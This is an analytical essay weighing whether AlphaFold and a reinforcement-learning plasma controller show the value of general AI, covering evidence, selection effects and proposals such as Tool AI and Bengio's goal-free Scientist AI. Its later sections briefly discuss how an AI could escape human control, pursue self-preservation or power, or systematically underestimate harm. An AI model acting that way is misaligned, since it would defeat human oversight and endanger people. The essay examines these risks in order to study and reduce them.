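# Whether Narrow Scientific AI Successes Are Evidence for the Benefits of General AI

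## What people infer from AlphaFold

AlphaFold is Google DeepMind's AI system for predicting a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence. It produces predictions in minutes or hours that are good enough to guide laboratory work that might otherwise take months or years. Its public database holds more than 200 million predictions. Two of its developers, Demis Hassabis and John Jumper, shared half of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry.

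People also cite AlphaFold in arguments about general AI, meaning roughly a system that can do all the mental work people do. Leaders of several large companies that want to build general AI treat AlphaFold as an early example of what it would do for science. Critics, many of whom think general AI is dangerous, reply that AlphaFold is superb at its one job, so people can have the benefits without the danger of general AI. A third group doubts that a shortage of intelligence is what slows science down.

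### Generality, autonomy and capability

Developers build and train a specialized system, often called narrow AI, for one task or one family of tasks. The physicist Anthony Aguirre lists AlphaFold as an example in *Keep the Future Human* (2025), along with chess programs and image recognition software. A general-purpose model learns from broad data and can do many unrelated tasks, including some it wasn't trained for. Most are large language models, such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. An agent is an AI system that plans and carries out many steps toward a goal with little human direction.

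Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is harder to define, because people use the term differently. In an interview with his Google colleague James Manyika, *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science* (Hassabis and Manyika, 2026), Hassabis defines it as a system with all the cognitive capabilities of the human mind. OpenAI's charter defines it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Aguirre requires it to match top human experts at essentially every cognitive task. A system that could answer any scientific question but never acted on its own might be AGI by Hassabis's definition but would not be by OpenAI's.

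That example works because generality, autonomy and capability are separate properties, and a system can have a lot of one and little of the others. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, a proposal from Google DeepMind, put performance and generality on the two sides of a grid and grade autonomy on a scale of its own. AlphaFold lands in the box for "Superhuman Narrow AI": it beats every human expert, at a single task. The ChatGPT of 2023 lands in the general column but on its lowest AI rung, since it could attempt almost anything and did most of it no better than an unskilled person, or only somewhat better. For autonomy, Keep the Future Human's *Engineering the future* offers a bot that bids in auctions, which acts by itself and is neither general nor especially capable. (Autonomy is also the hardest of the three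 to grade. Morris and colleagues give protein folding as an example of AI that drives the work while people assist, though a biologist still has to hand AlphaFold a sequence and decide what to do with the shape.)

Generality also comes in degrees. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, propose several levels of it, and *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of such schemes, reports their complaint that the Google DeepMind grid has only two columns, narrow and general. In *Claude was trained on protein sequences at scale* (November 2026), Tu gave language models the start of little-studied bacterial proteins and asked for the next amino acid. Claude Fable 5.2, a general-purpose model from the company Anthropic, did better than every open protein language model in the comparison, all of which are specialized systems trained only on protein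 sequences. This somewhat supports the complaint, since a general-purpose model can evidently have a good deal of specialist training.

### Two arguments from one case

The developers' argument runs like this:

1. An AI system solved a great scientific problem that had been open for about fifty years.
2. AI is becoming more general and more capable.
3. So more general AI will solve many great scientific problems.

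Manyika introduces AlphaFold as Hassabis's first "proof point" for the larger ambition of using AI to solve problems in science. The title of Fortune's *Google DeepMind’s AlphaFold shows why science may be AI’s killer app* (2025) generalizes from AlphaFold to AI as a whole. Jennifer Listgarten, who works on AI and biology at Berkeley, writes in *The perpetual motion machine of AI-generated data* (2023) that people ask her whether AlphaFold means that language models have limitless potential in science.

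The critics start from the same fact:

1. An AI system solved a great scientific problem that had been open for about fifty years.
2. That system was specialized.
3. So the world does not need general AI to get benefits of this kind.

Aguirre's version promises "(almost) everything humanity wants, without AGI", from tools that stay under human control.

The shared first premise is a little too strong. John Moult, a founder of the blind contest that demonstrated AlphaFold's accuracy, said in 2020 that it had "largely solved" the structure problem. But Scientific American's *DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team. Here’s why scientists aren’t alarmed* explains that the phrase applies to a particular benchmark. Many proteins switch between shapes as they work, and researchers still struggle to predict those changes. Even if we accept the premise, neither conclusion follows from the arguments as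 stated.

The developers need a further premise, that whatever made AlphaFold work will carry over to general systems, and it might not. AlphaFold is a network of 93 million parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets), and it learned from measured protein structures and protein sequences. It cannot design an experiment. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), by Google DeepMind researchers, cites AlphaFold to show that AI can beat the best humans at some tasks, but argues for the trend toward generality on other grounds, with a language model as the example. It adds that many of the superhuman systems so far, including AlphaFold, appear to use methods quite unlike human ones.

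The critics also need to show that the other problems worth solving are enough like protein structure for someone to build a specialized system for each, which one success cannot establish.

The two conclusions can both be true, because general AI might solve many problems that specialized systems could also have solved, perhaps later or at greater expense. The two sides disagree about how much general systems would add.

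Much of the confusion comes from treating three different claims as one: the existence claim (some large benefits come from specialized systems), the majority claim (most large benefits do) and the forecast claim (the successes of specialized systems predict those of general ones).

One good example is enough to support the existence claim, and AlphaFold is one if its effects turn out to be large when measured. The majority claim is about a proportion, and we can't work out a share of the total benefits from a single case. That claim is also ambiguous, since it could mean most of the benefits so far or most of the benefits AI could ever bring. A critic with evidence for the first may end up asserting the second.

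The forecast claim needs a mechanism, and the physicist Michael Nielsen suggests one in *How is AI impacting science?* (2023). During training, AlphaFold has to fill in amino acids missing from related protein sequences, much as a language model fills in missing words, and what it learns from this plentiful genetic data helps it with the scarcer data on protein shapes. Nielsen expects large models that learn from text, images, code and genetic data to do the same across many fields and gradually outperform special-purpose systems, but in 2023 called this "merely a story and an intuition". Some evidence has since come from OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* (November 2026), in which general-purpose models design proteins and laboratory tests found evidence of binding across five targets. Some people have since declared specialized models obsolete. Ouyang's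 *Frontier models fold proteins with recall, not reasoning* disputes this because the models may be remembering proteins from their training data. The evidence in this dispute comes from general-purpose models and has little to do with AlphaFold's own success.

### How far one success should move anyone

An observation helps to decide between two hypotheses only if one of them made it more probable than the other did. The size of the help is the ratio of the two probabilities, and the rule for using it is short:

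odds afterwards = odds beforehand × (probability of the observation on one view ÷ its probability on the other)

Suppose the critics' view is that specialized systems can deliver most of the large scientific benefits of AI, and the developers' view is that most of those benefits will need general systems. Suppose also, purely for illustration, that a success like AlphaFold, the most famous in the field, had a probability of 0.9 if the critics are right and 0.6 if the developers are. The ratio is 0.9 ÷ 0.6, or 1.5. Someone who began at even odds should therefore move to 1.5 to 1 in the critics' favor, a small shift from 50 to 60 percent.

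The developers' view never ruled out AlphaFold, so the 0.6 is less generous to them than it may look. Hassabis's company, which aims to build AGI, made AlphaFold. A person can think that most hard problems will need general systems and still expect specialized ones to solve a few first. If the developers' view made AlphaFold just as likely as the critics' view did, the ratio is 1 and AlphaFold shouldn't change anyone's odds. Moving from even odds to 90 percent takes a ratio of 9, say 0.9 against 0.1, which would mean the developers' view had made AlphaFold very unlikely.

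Six successes with a likelihood ratio of 1.5 each multiply to about 11, which would take an observer who started at 50 percent to 92 percent. But the ratios can be multiplied this way only if each success is new evidence given the ones before it. Six problems that one laboratory picked by the same criteria are closer to one piece of evidence than six.

Later news about AlphaFold can be even weaker evidence than AlphaFold itself. In the summer of 2026, the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had dissolved the AlphaFold team. Moult said in Scientific American that the company had done what it set out to do, and Debora Marks, a computational biologist at Harvard, said she would have made the same decision: "Why would you carry on if you were already done?" A company would close a finished project whether or not the future belongs to general systems, so the closure is weak evidence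 that DeepMind thinks it does.

AlphaFold is strong evidence on a different question, whether machine learning can solve a hard problem in natural science. An average protein could in principle take something like 10^300 shapes, far too many to check one by one, and it was a serious possibility that no neural network would learn enough from the available data to find the right one. AlphaFold did learn enough, and Hassabis concludes that ordinary computers can model more of nature's complexity than people had supposed. That seems right, at least for proteins. Developers and critics agree that machine learning can solve a problem of this kind.

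### The problem was chosen

Google DeepMind chose protein structure prediction deliberately. Hassabis says that the company looks for problems with a vast space of possible answers, enough data or a good simulator, and a clear objective. Moult says the company wanted a problem where it could tell clearly whether it had succeeded. Listgarten says this was arguably the only challenge in biology, and possibly in all the sciences, that the company could have tackled successfully.

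This makes AlphaFold an example of a selection effect. When the rule for picking cases also favors success, success among the picked cases is weak evidence about the rest. A surgeon who operates only on the healthiest patients will have an excellent record, but that record should not reassure a sick patient much.

AlphaFold's success gives little evidence of how many important scientific problems specialized systems can solve. Suppose, hypothetically, that one important problem in ten suits such systems, and that they succeed on 90 percent of those. They would solve 9 percent of all important problems if they failed on all the others, and 54 percent if they succeeded on half of the others. The critics' case would be much stronger at 54 percent than at 9, but AlphaFold's success is equally probable in both cases because its problem came from the suitable tenth.

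The "one in ten" is made up, and the real share is in dispute. Hassabis thinks that "a lot of problems" fit his description. Listgarten thinks very few do, and RNA, the molecule that carries genetic messages in cells, illustrates why. AlphaFold trained on roughly 170,000 proteins of known structure, but as of 2022 scientists had only 1,663 RNA structures. The two disagree partly about simulators. Hassabis would use simulated data where measurements are scarce. Listgarten warns that AI-generated data cannot create information from nothing, but accepts that a simulation built on known physics can supply some. How many fields have a simulator good enough to learn from remains an empirical question. Their views are closer on the difficulty of finding the right questions. Listgarten suspects that the most interesting questions may be ones nobody has yet formulated, and Hassabis calls asking the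 right question the hardest part of science.

Selection also affects how large the benefits are. Hassabis looks for what he calls root-node problems, whose solution opens new branches of research. If he picks well, the typical specialized system will bring smaller benefits than AlphaFold, even when it works. Critics who multiply AlphaFold's benefits by the number of sciences would then overestimate what specialized systems can deliver.

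A suitable problem was necessary for AlphaFold's success, but it was not sufficient. More than a hundred other groups worked on the same problem in the 2020 contest, and the next-best method's average error was about three times as large as AlphaFold's.

Developers can reply to the selection effect that general systems are meant for precisely the messy problems it leaves out. Nielsen came to hold something close to this view. Asked at a talk how useful AI would be where clean data are lacking, Nielsen answered that the prospects had looked poor a year earlier, but that language models' ability to carry knowledge from one domain to another had changed that assessment. The argument is reasonable, but it rests on language models, which have a selection effect of their own. In *The AI folks don't seem to understand intelligence*, the Bloomberg columnist Gautam Mukunda (2026) observes that the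 fields AI has changed most, coding, mathematics and weather forecasting, all have plentiful data, rapid feedback and clear right answers. Mukunda argues that intelligence is applied first where feedback is fastest, so the remaining problems are those where it is less useful. The example is curing cancer, which requires experiments on living systems that can take years to respond. The observation about coding and mathematics is hard to dispute. The claim about the remaining problems is a prediction, and a general-purpose model's success on a slow, poorly measured problem would be evidence against it, while another AlphaFold would not.

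## How AlphaFold and the plasma controller work

AlphaFold relied heavily on information that evolution and decades of laboratory work had already supplied, which affects how far its success carries over to other problems. The plasma controller, a neural network that shapes the hot gas inside a fusion device, learned in a simulator instead.

### From a sequence to a shape

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape, and that shape largely determines what the protein does. In 1972 the chemist Christian Anfinsen proposed that the sequence of amino acids should in theory be enough to fix the shape, and researchers set out to calculate shape from sequence. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) describes two approaches. Some researchers simulated the physical forces between atoms, which took too much computation even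 for moderately sized proteins. Others looked for clues in the evolutionary history of proteins. AlphaFold 2, the version that succeeded in 2020, draws on both approaches but depends heavily on the evolutionary clues.

AlphaFold begins with the protein's sequence, written as a string of letters. Standard programs search databases for related proteins, mostly from other organisms. One of these databases, which the AlphaFold team made, covers 2.2 billion sequences. The programs then line up the relatives in a table called a multiple sequence alignment, with a row for each protein and a column for each position in the chain. If some relatives have known structures, the network also receives a few of those structures.

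The alignment is useful because positions that touch tend to change together. Suppose position 20 has a positive charge and, in the folded protein, touches a negative charge at position 85, far away along the chain. If a mutation makes position 20 negative, the two will repel each other and the protein might stop working. It is more likely to keep working if position 85 switches to positive. Columns 20 and 85 will therefore vary together across many species, which lets someone who has never seen the protein guess that the two positions are neighbors. Enough guesses like this leave only a few possible overall shapes.

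This idea is much older than AlphaFold. *The breakthrough in protein structure prediction* (Lupas, Pereira and colleagues, 2021) explains that it took so long to work because two positions can also vary together without touching, and methods that looked at one pair at a time couldn't distinguish these pairs from pairs that touch. Around 2010 researchers began to analyze all the pairs at once, and by 2017 neural networks could predict contacts well even for proteins with few known relatives. DeepMind's first AlphaFold, in 2018, used a network to predict distances and a separate procedure to build a shape that fitted them. AlphaFold 2 is a single network that goes from the sequences to the positions of the atoms, so training could adjust every part of it to make the final shape more accurate.

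The first half of that network, called the Evoformer, works on two tables, the alignment and a table with an entry for every pair of positions in the protein. The second table gradually accumulates information about where those positions lie relative to each other. The Evoformer updates both tables 48 times, largely by attention, an operation in which a network learns how much weight to give each part of its input when it updates another part. Attention is also central to language models. The Evoformer uses each table to help update the other. A rough idea of which positions are close makes the alignment easier to interpret, and a better interpretation of the alignment refines that idea.

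The pair table also has to describe something that can exist in three dimensions. If position A is 5 ångströms from B (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a meter) and B is 6 ångströms from C, then A and C can be at most 11 apart. The designers therefore based many of the updates on triangles of positions, so that the entries for A–B and B–C help correct the entry for A–C.

The second half, the structure module, treats each amino acid as a separate rigid piece with a position and an orientation. All the pieces start at the same point, facing the same way, and the module moves and rotates them in several rounds. The pieces don't have to join up properly during these rounds, so the module can fix one part of the protein without moving the rest of the chain. The whole network then runs again with its own output as an extra input.

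Jumper and colleagues trained extra structure modules to show the predicted shape after each of the Evoformer's updates. The network found the right shape for one protein within the first few updates. It kept rearranging pieces of a difficult protein from the virus that causes COVID-19 through nearly all of the updates. AlphaFold's final step uses a physical model of the forces between atoms to repair impossible bonds, which makes the shape more chemically plausible but no more accurate.

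AlphaFold also gives each amino acid a confidence score from 0 to 100, called pLDDT, which estimates how accurately the network has placed it relative to its surroundings. On 10,795 protein chains newer than the training data, the correlation between average confidence and actual accuracy was 0.76. Much of the system's practical value comes from these scores, because biologists can use them to decide which regions of a prediction to rely on.

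### What the training data cost

AlphaFold trained on structures from the Protein Data Bank, a public archive of protein structures that scientists have worked out by experiment (DeepMind, *AlphaFold*, 2020). Kohli (2026) writes in *Unlocking Scientific Intuition & Reasoning at Digital Speed* that a single structure can take years and cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. Even at $100,000 each, the full training set of about 170,000 structures would cost $17 billion. The main training run took about eleven days on 128 cores of Google's AI processors. A critic who wants an AlphaFold for another field should probably worry more about paying for the data than about building the network.

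The team found a way to add to the training data. They used an early version of the network to predict shapes for about 356,000 sequences, kept the confident predictions, and trained a new network from scratch on a mixture of three quarters predictions and one quarter experimental structures. The new network was considerably more accurate. This doesn't contradict Listgarten's warning about AI-generated data, because the sequences were real, and each came with an alignment of real related sequences.

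AlphaFold 2's accuracy drops substantially when the alignment has fewer than about 30 related sequences, and going beyond about 100 helps only a little. It is also much weaker on proteins that get their shape mainly from contact with other kinds of protein.

### The blind test

CASP, the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction, is a contest held every two years. The organizers collect proteins whose structures experimenters have only just determined, or are about to, and release only their sequences. Assessors then compare the predictions with the real structures without knowing which group made which prediction. The fourteenth round, CASP14, was in 2020.

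CASP's main measure is the global distance test, or GDT. The assessors lay the predicted shape over the real one and calculate the percentage of amino acids that lie within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms of their correct positions. The score is the average of these four figures. A prediction with 70 percent of its amino acids within 1 ångström, 90 percent within 2, 98 percent within 4 and all of them within 8 would score 89.5. Lupas and colleagues give a rough guide in which 20 is close to random, 50 means that the overall fold is right, and above 80 the details start to be right as well. Moult informally considers a score of about 90 competitive with experiment.

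AlphaFold 2's median score was 92.4, and on the hardest category of proteins it was 87.0. The best predictions from other groups for the hardest proteins usually scored below 60, which means they captured little more than the general fold. AlphaFold 2's median error in the protein's backbone was 0.96 ångströms, less than the width of a carbon atom (about 1.4 ångströms), compared with 2.8 for the next-best method.

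The 0.96 figure slightly understates the error because it leaves out the worst-fitting 5 percent of each protein. The contest also covered only 87 protein domains (sections that fold as a unit), so Jumper and colleagues tested AlphaFold on 3,144 newer protein chains that had no close match in the training data. The median error there was 1.46 ångströms, still about the width of an atom.

The results were so good that the assessors became suspicious, and one of them remarked that the unidentified group had either nearly solved the problem or cheated. Lupas's own laboratory had X-ray data for a protein from a heat-loving microbe but had failed for almost ten years to determine its structure, so there was no known answer to copy. The laboratory used AlphaFold's prediction as a starting point and solved the structure readily. I think this is better evidence than the scores, because the prediction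 helped with a problem on which experts were stuck.

### AlphaFold 3 and the problems that remain

Many proteins work by binding to other molecules. *Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3* (Abramson, Adler et al., 2024) introduced a model that predicts the shape of complexes that can include proteins, DNA, RNA, ions and small molecules such as drugs. AlphaFold 3 relies less on the alignment than AlphaFold 2 and replaces its structure module with a diffusion module, which works much as image generators do. In training, the network receives the true positions of atoms with random noise added and learns to recover the originals. To make a prediction, it starts from random positions and removes the noise step by step.

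This makes it easier to handle any kind of molecule, but the network can also predict orderly structure in parts of a protein that have no fixed shape. Abramson and colleagues greatly reduced this problem by adding to the training data predictions from an earlier version of AlphaFold, in which these parts appear as long, loose loops.

AlphaFold 3 did substantially better than strong tools built specifically for each category in all but one of the categories compared. It even beat traditional programs for fitting drugs to proteins when those programs had information from the solved structure and AlphaFold 3 did not. The more general system therefore mostly won within structural biology. This gives the developers' side some support, but only for a modest kind of generality, across molecules that obey the same chemistry and whose structures are stored in the same archive.

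Predicting how proteins move is still a problem. The Protein Data Bank mostly shows proteins in a single static state, and AlphaFold 3 predicts states of that kind. The protein cereblon, for example, is open when alone and closed when it holds certain drugs, but AlphaFold 3 predicts the closed shape in both cases. *Modeling Alternative Conformational States in CASP16*, which covers the 2024 round of the contest, reports significantly lower accuracy for proteins with several shapes than for those with one.

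Complexes of several proteins are also hard to predict. According to *Assessment of Protein Complex Predictions in CASP16*, more than 30 percent of the complexes in that round were highly challenging, and each group predicted only about a quarter of those correctly. Many of the difficult complexes involved antibodies, which are important in medicine.

Predicting where a drug molecule sits on a protein is a different task from predicting how strongly it binds. AlphaFold 3 predicted position better than all the participants in CASP16 in 2024. *Assessment of Pharmaceutical Protein–Ligand Pose and Affinity Predictions in CASP16* reports that the groups' predictions of binding strength did not improve after the organizers gave them the experimental structures partway through. Even perfect structures from AlphaFold would therefore have left most of the problem of predicting binding strength unsolved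 for those groups.

In February 2026 Isomorphic Labs, the drug discovery company that grew out of DeepMind's work, announced a system that more than doubles AlphaFold 3's accuracy on the least familiar combinations of protein and drug. It also predicts binding strength better than the best physics-based methods. The new system is also specialized, which mildly supports the critics' argument.

### Teaching a network to hold a plasma

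Nuclear fusion requires a plasma, a gas so hot that its atoms have broken up into charged particles. A tokamak is a ring-shaped chamber that uses magnetic fields to hold the plasma away from its walls. Coils around the chamber produce the fields, and the voltages on the coils have to change constantly because the plasma drifts and deforms.

Engineers normally calculate the coil currents in advance and then design separate controllers for the plasma's position and current, often with another layer for its shape. This usually works, but each new shape requires a lot of redesign. *Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning* (Degrave, Felici and colleagues, 2022) describes a single neural network that replaced all of this. DeepMind and EPFL's Swiss Plasma Center developed the network and used it on TCV, EPFL's research tokamak, whose chamber is 1.5 meters high. Ten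 thousand times a second, the network takes in about 90 magnetic and electrical measurements and sets the voltages on 19 coils.

The team trained the network by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward for the results, and shifts toward actions that bring higher rewards. Early attempts are mostly bad, so the team used a simulator that calculates how the coils and the plasma affect each other. At each step, a formula scored the simulated plasma from 0 to 1 on how well it matched the targets for shape, position and current. If the plasma broke a limit, such as the one on coil current, the run ended with a large penalty. The team generally ran 5,000 copies of the simulator in parallel for one to three days.

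Training used two networks: an "actor" that chose the voltages and a "critic" that estimated how much reward would follow. The actor also runs on the tokamak, where it has 50 microseconds to respond, so it had to be small. It has 266,280 parameters, about 1/350 as many as AlphaFold. The critic was used only in training, so it could be larger and keep a memory of earlier measurements. A critic without memory did worse, even with almost five times as many parameters.

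A controller that works well in a simulator can fail on the real machine because no simulator is exact. The team added realistic delays and sensor noise, and varied properties such as the plasma's pressure and electrical resistance from run to run while hiding their values from the actor. They also penalized the network for entering conditions where they knew the simulator was unreliable. The network then controlled the real plasma without further training.

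In each experiment a conventional controller formed the plasma and then handed over. In the first test the network changed the plasma's current, stretched it, moved it by 10 centimeters and prepared it for shutdown, with a typical error in shape of 0.75 centimeters against a goal of 2. Later experiments produced:

- a tall, narrow plasma, which holds heat better but is less stable
- a shape proposed for ITER, the large international tokamak
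- a cross section like a backward D, which physicists call negative triangularity
- a "snowflake", which spreads the escaping particles over several places on the wall
- two separate "droplets" of plasma in the chamber at once, for the full 200 milliseconds of the test

Degrave and colleagues think existing methods could probably have held the droplets too, after a great deal of work. With reinforcement learning, they only had to change the starting conditions and the reward. The main benefit is that physicists can try new shapes with much less effort, which is valuable in a field still looking for the best one.

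The experiments did not produce net energy, meaning more energy from fusion than the machine consumes, and were not meant to. The simulator left out how heating redistributes pressure and current within the plasma, so it would have predicted energy output poorly. Kohli, who leads DeepMind's science program, writes that the system brings fusion power "closer to reality", which is fair if "closer" means that one difficult part of the engineering has become easier.

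In *Avoiding fusion plasma tearing instability with deep reinforcement learning*, Seo, Kim and colleagues (2024) later applied the same general method to a disturbance in which the magnetic field lines break and reconnect. In *Learning plasma dynamics and robust rampdown trajectories with predict-first experiments at TCV*, Wang, Pau and colleagues (2025) returned to the Lausanne machine to work on shutting a plasma down safely. One member of the 2025 team works at Commonwealth Fusion Systems, a fusion company.

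### Three conditions, and a problem that fails them

Hassabis's Nobel lecture, *Accelerating scientific discovery with AI* (2024), also includes the three conditions that guide DeepMind's choice of problems: a vast search space, a clear objective, and enough data or a good simulator. In the later conversation with Manyika, these conditions apply to today's AI techniques, so a problem that doesn't meet them now might become suitable later.

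Protein structure prediction easily meets the criteria. A protein has far too many possible shapes to check, and the archive and the sequence databases supply the data. AlphaFold 2's training mainly rewarded agreement with structures that people had already measured, so the data also supplied the objective. The training did not minimize the protein's free energy, although Hassabis and Manyika discuss free energy as the sort of quantity that a natural system might minimize, and Anfinsen thought that proteins settle into the shape with the least free energy.

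The plasma controller also meets the conditions, with a simulator in place of the archive as its source of data. If each of the 19 coils had only ten voltage settings, there would be 10^19 combinations at every step and 10^190,000 possible sequences in one second. The first condition, a large search space, explains why brute force fails, but it rules out very few problems because almost any problem with many steps has a space this large. Most problems that don't meet the conditions fail on the data or the objective.

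The objective can also be clear because someone has chosen a smaller question. People want cheap power from fusion, but the controller was rewarded for matching a plasma shape. They often want medicines from protein science, but AlphaFold's target was a structure. Both choices were sensible, but a critic who counts these successes as evidence about energy or medicine has to show that the smaller question was the main obstacle to the larger goal.

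When doctors can recognize a disease only by its symptoms, its cause could be any combination of genes, infections, chemicals and immune reactions. Nobody can define the full range of possibilities, because the cause may be something nobody has thought to measure. Predicting a protein's shape is different, because every possible shape is an arrangement of known atoms.

The data would be a problem too. Records from thousands of patients might show that most have inflamed tissue, but the inflammation could be a cause of the disease or a result of it. Protein researchers also had to separate the correlations they wanted from the others, but they could check their methods against large families of sequences and many measured structures. Researchers studying a single disease would have no comparable set of known answers. A simulator could help if it modeled the relevant parts of the human body,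 but Hassabis describes even a simulation of a yeast cell as a future step.

There is also no formula for scoring a proposed cause of a disease. Researchers might have to block the cause in patients and wait years to see whether the patients recover. If they don't, the drug may have failed even though the theory was right. The symptoms might even come from several different diseases, in which case there is no single cause to find.

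Specialized systems can still help with parts of such a problem. AlphaFold can predict the structure of a suspect protein, and AlphaMissense, a related DeepMind system, predicts whether changing one amino acid in a protein is likely to cause disease. Someone has to decide which proteins to suspect, however. General systems may help with that, but they also need a clear objective. Kohli reports that AI agents that generate hypotheses tend to find solutions that violate assumptions the scientists never wrote down.

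## The case that specialized tools are enough

In Keep the Future Human, Aguirre wants people to keep asking the scientific questions, with AI giving them much better tools. He writes that to improve nuclear physics, "we don't need AI to be a nuclear physicist – we have those!" He would also give powerful tools to biologists, chemists and medical researchers, and expects them to make enormous gains.

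Aguirre would forbid only systems that are highly capable, highly general and highly autonomous. According to the Keep The Future Human website, nobody should build systems with all three properties "until we can guarantee they are secure". He calls everything else Tool AI. He worries least about systems with one of these properties, and thinks those with two are more useful but riskier. He doesn't claim that tools are harmless, and compares them to a chainsaw rather than a pet tiger.

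Aguirre expects to lose "surprisingly little" this way, partly because many of the most capable AI systems are narrow and take little computation to train. AlphaFold took about 1/100,000 as much computation as GPT-4, the language model OpenAI released in 2023. Aguirre wants to cap the computation developers can use, and a cap meant to stop superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) would still allow many systems like AlphaFold. He also quotes the economist Michael Webb, who thinks language models of GPT-4's size could power 20 or 30 years of "incredible economic growth" even if nobody trained a bigger one.

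The guarantee is a demanding condition because Aguirre wants a probability of failure and a reason to believe it, as engineers provide for other dangerous machines. He hopes for mathematical proofs that, for example, people can always switch a system off. Programmers can prove such things about short programs, but he calls extending the method to AI itself "very ambitious". The wait could therefore be long, and he admits that the delay in curing diseases would be "a real cost".

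### The argument from waiting

Aguirre has a second argument for people who think AGI would bring something enormous that tools never could:

1. If we wait until AGI is safe, almost everyone will still get its benefits.
2. If we rush and it goes wrong, we could lose everything, permanently.
3. So we should wait.

This argument doesn't depend on how good the tools are, and it would hold even if AlphaFold had been useless. Its weak point is the phrase "almost everyone".

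*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) points out that about 170,000 people die every day. That is 62 million a year, or roughly 0.75 percent of the people alive. The phrase "almost everyone" is fair for a three-year wait, in which about 2 percent would die, but hard to defend for a thirty-year wait, in which more than a fifth would.

Suppose, generously, that AGI would prevent all these deaths from its first day, and count only the lives of people alive now. Waiting a year would then lose 0.75 percent of those lives, while extinction would lose all of them. Waiting is worthwhile if it lowers the probability of extinction by more than 0.75 percentage points. A year's wait would be justified if it cut the risk from 10 percent to 9, but not if it cut it from 1 percent to 0.5.

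Bostrom, a philosopher who has written about the dangers of superintelligence for decades, compares building it to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise be fatal. He assumes that people alive today have 40 years left on average, and that medicine developed by a superintelligence would raise this to 1,400 by keeping everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old. If launching it has a probability *x* of killing everyone at once, then launching increases life expectancy when

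(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any *x* below about 97 percent. The threshold depends heavily on the 1,400. If superintelligence added only 20 years, it would fall to 33 percent.

There are two problems with using the 97 percent figure against Aguirre. First, it comes from comparing a launch today with no launch ever, and Aguirre proposes neither. Second, the same arithmetic would justify a treatment that was certain to kill 97 percent of humanity immediately and let the other 3 percent live for 1,400 years. Hardly anyone would accept such a treatment, so average life expectancy can't be all that matters.

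Bostrom's more detailed models allow for waiting, and they make a much weaker case against it. The best delay is usually under ten years and can be zero, but it is longer when the initial risk is very high and safety research is slow. (He assumes a constant death rate before AGI. The rate that gives people 40 more years on average is 2.5 percent a year, over three times the current one, so using it would overstate the harm from a short delay.) In many of the cases he considers, Bostrom would have developers move quickly to AGI and then pause briefly before fully deploying it, whereas Aguirre would have them stop before building it.

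Bostrom also accepts that a medical breakthrough could make a much longer wait worthwhile, and that specialized AI might produce it. If we became confident that age-related decline would fall by 90 percent within five years, he thinks it might make sense to wait fifty years to launch AGI, because most of us would still be alive. The argument for waiting is therefore stronger if specialized tools work well in medicine, because fewer people would die during the wait.

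All of this counts only people who already exist. Someone who also cares about future generations should accept a much longer delay for the same reduction in risk, since extinction would prevent those lives. But McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, points out that superintelligence could reduce other threats to humanity, such as engineered diseases, and that delay tends to lower the total risk only if the risk from AI is high relative to the others combined. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström thinks the risk from AI is that high. In *full speed ahead* he calls the case for rushing "abhorrent", and at 58, he worries that AI will kill him before he reaches 65.

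### A stricter proposal and a more permissive one

The German novelist Karl von Wendt reached a similar but stricter conclusion in 2023. Aguirre counts some general systems as tools, while von Wendt wants developers to turn from general intelligence to powerful narrow AI. His main example is AlphaFold, which he considers more valuable to humanity than language models. He also thinks it is safe because a system that predicts protein shapes doesn't need a model of the world that includes itself, so it has no basis for trying to preserve itself or gain power.

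Von Wendt suspects that nobody will ever be able to prove that a self-improving AGI shares human values, so the wait he proposes might never end. He also concedes that a collection of narrow systems would be far less capable than a superintelligence, and that building them all might be harder and more expensive.

One objection to von Wendt's plan is that without general AI we wouldn't know which narrow systems to build. He replies that an AGI only as intelligent as a human would by definition be no better at deciding this than human researchers. That is true of a single AGI, but a company could run a million copies.

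Yoshua Bengio, one of the pioneers of modern AI, has proposed a "Scientist AI" that would be general but have no goals. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) argue that an AI needs intelligence, goals, and ways of acting on the world to escape human control, and that removing any one of these should prevent most of the danger. The Scientist AI could act only by giving probabilities in answer to questions.

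The system would have two parts. One generates theories that could explain the available data. The other estimates how likely an answer is to be true by averaging the predictions of the plausible theories, giving more weight to those that are simple and fit the data well. Each extra bit needed to write a theory down halves its starting weight, so a theory 10 bits longer than its rival starts with 1/1,024 of the rival's weight.

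Such a system could help plan experiments. Suppose two theories of a disease are equally likely. Scientist AI would look for experiments where the theories predict opposite results, because a reliable measurement would then distinguish between them. People would carry out the experiments, and the results would go into the data for the next round.

Bengio and colleagues cite AlphaFold as evidence that scientific progress doesn't necessarily require agents. This is correct, although AlphaFold only predicts structures and does not generate theories or choose experiments. They add that narrow systems might be enough for most research "for now". For problems that need broader creativity, they suggest training narrow systems with a powerful general system that also has no goals.

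A later paper addresses whether an AI system could acquire goals during training. Language models learn to imitate people, who have goals, and developers then reward the models for answers that people like. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes labeling the training data to distinguish "someone wrote that X" from "X is true". The system would then learn to explain what people say instead of copying it. The training would never reward a prediction for its effects on the world.

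They prove that, under certain assumptions,

probability of a dangerous system ≤ *C* × *R*

*R* is the largest share of dangerous systems at any given level of performance on the training objective, before training favors some systems over others. *C* is the most that training could multiply this share. If *R* were one in a billion and *C* were 1,000, the probability of a dangerous system would be at most one in a million. The theorem does not give values for *R* or *C*, but the paper argues that both should be small because a dangerous system would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many questions, and nothing in training would reward it for doing so. The argument is plausible, but nobody has measured *R* or *C* for a working system. The guarantee also does not cover misuse or the safety of any agent that someone builds around the predictor.

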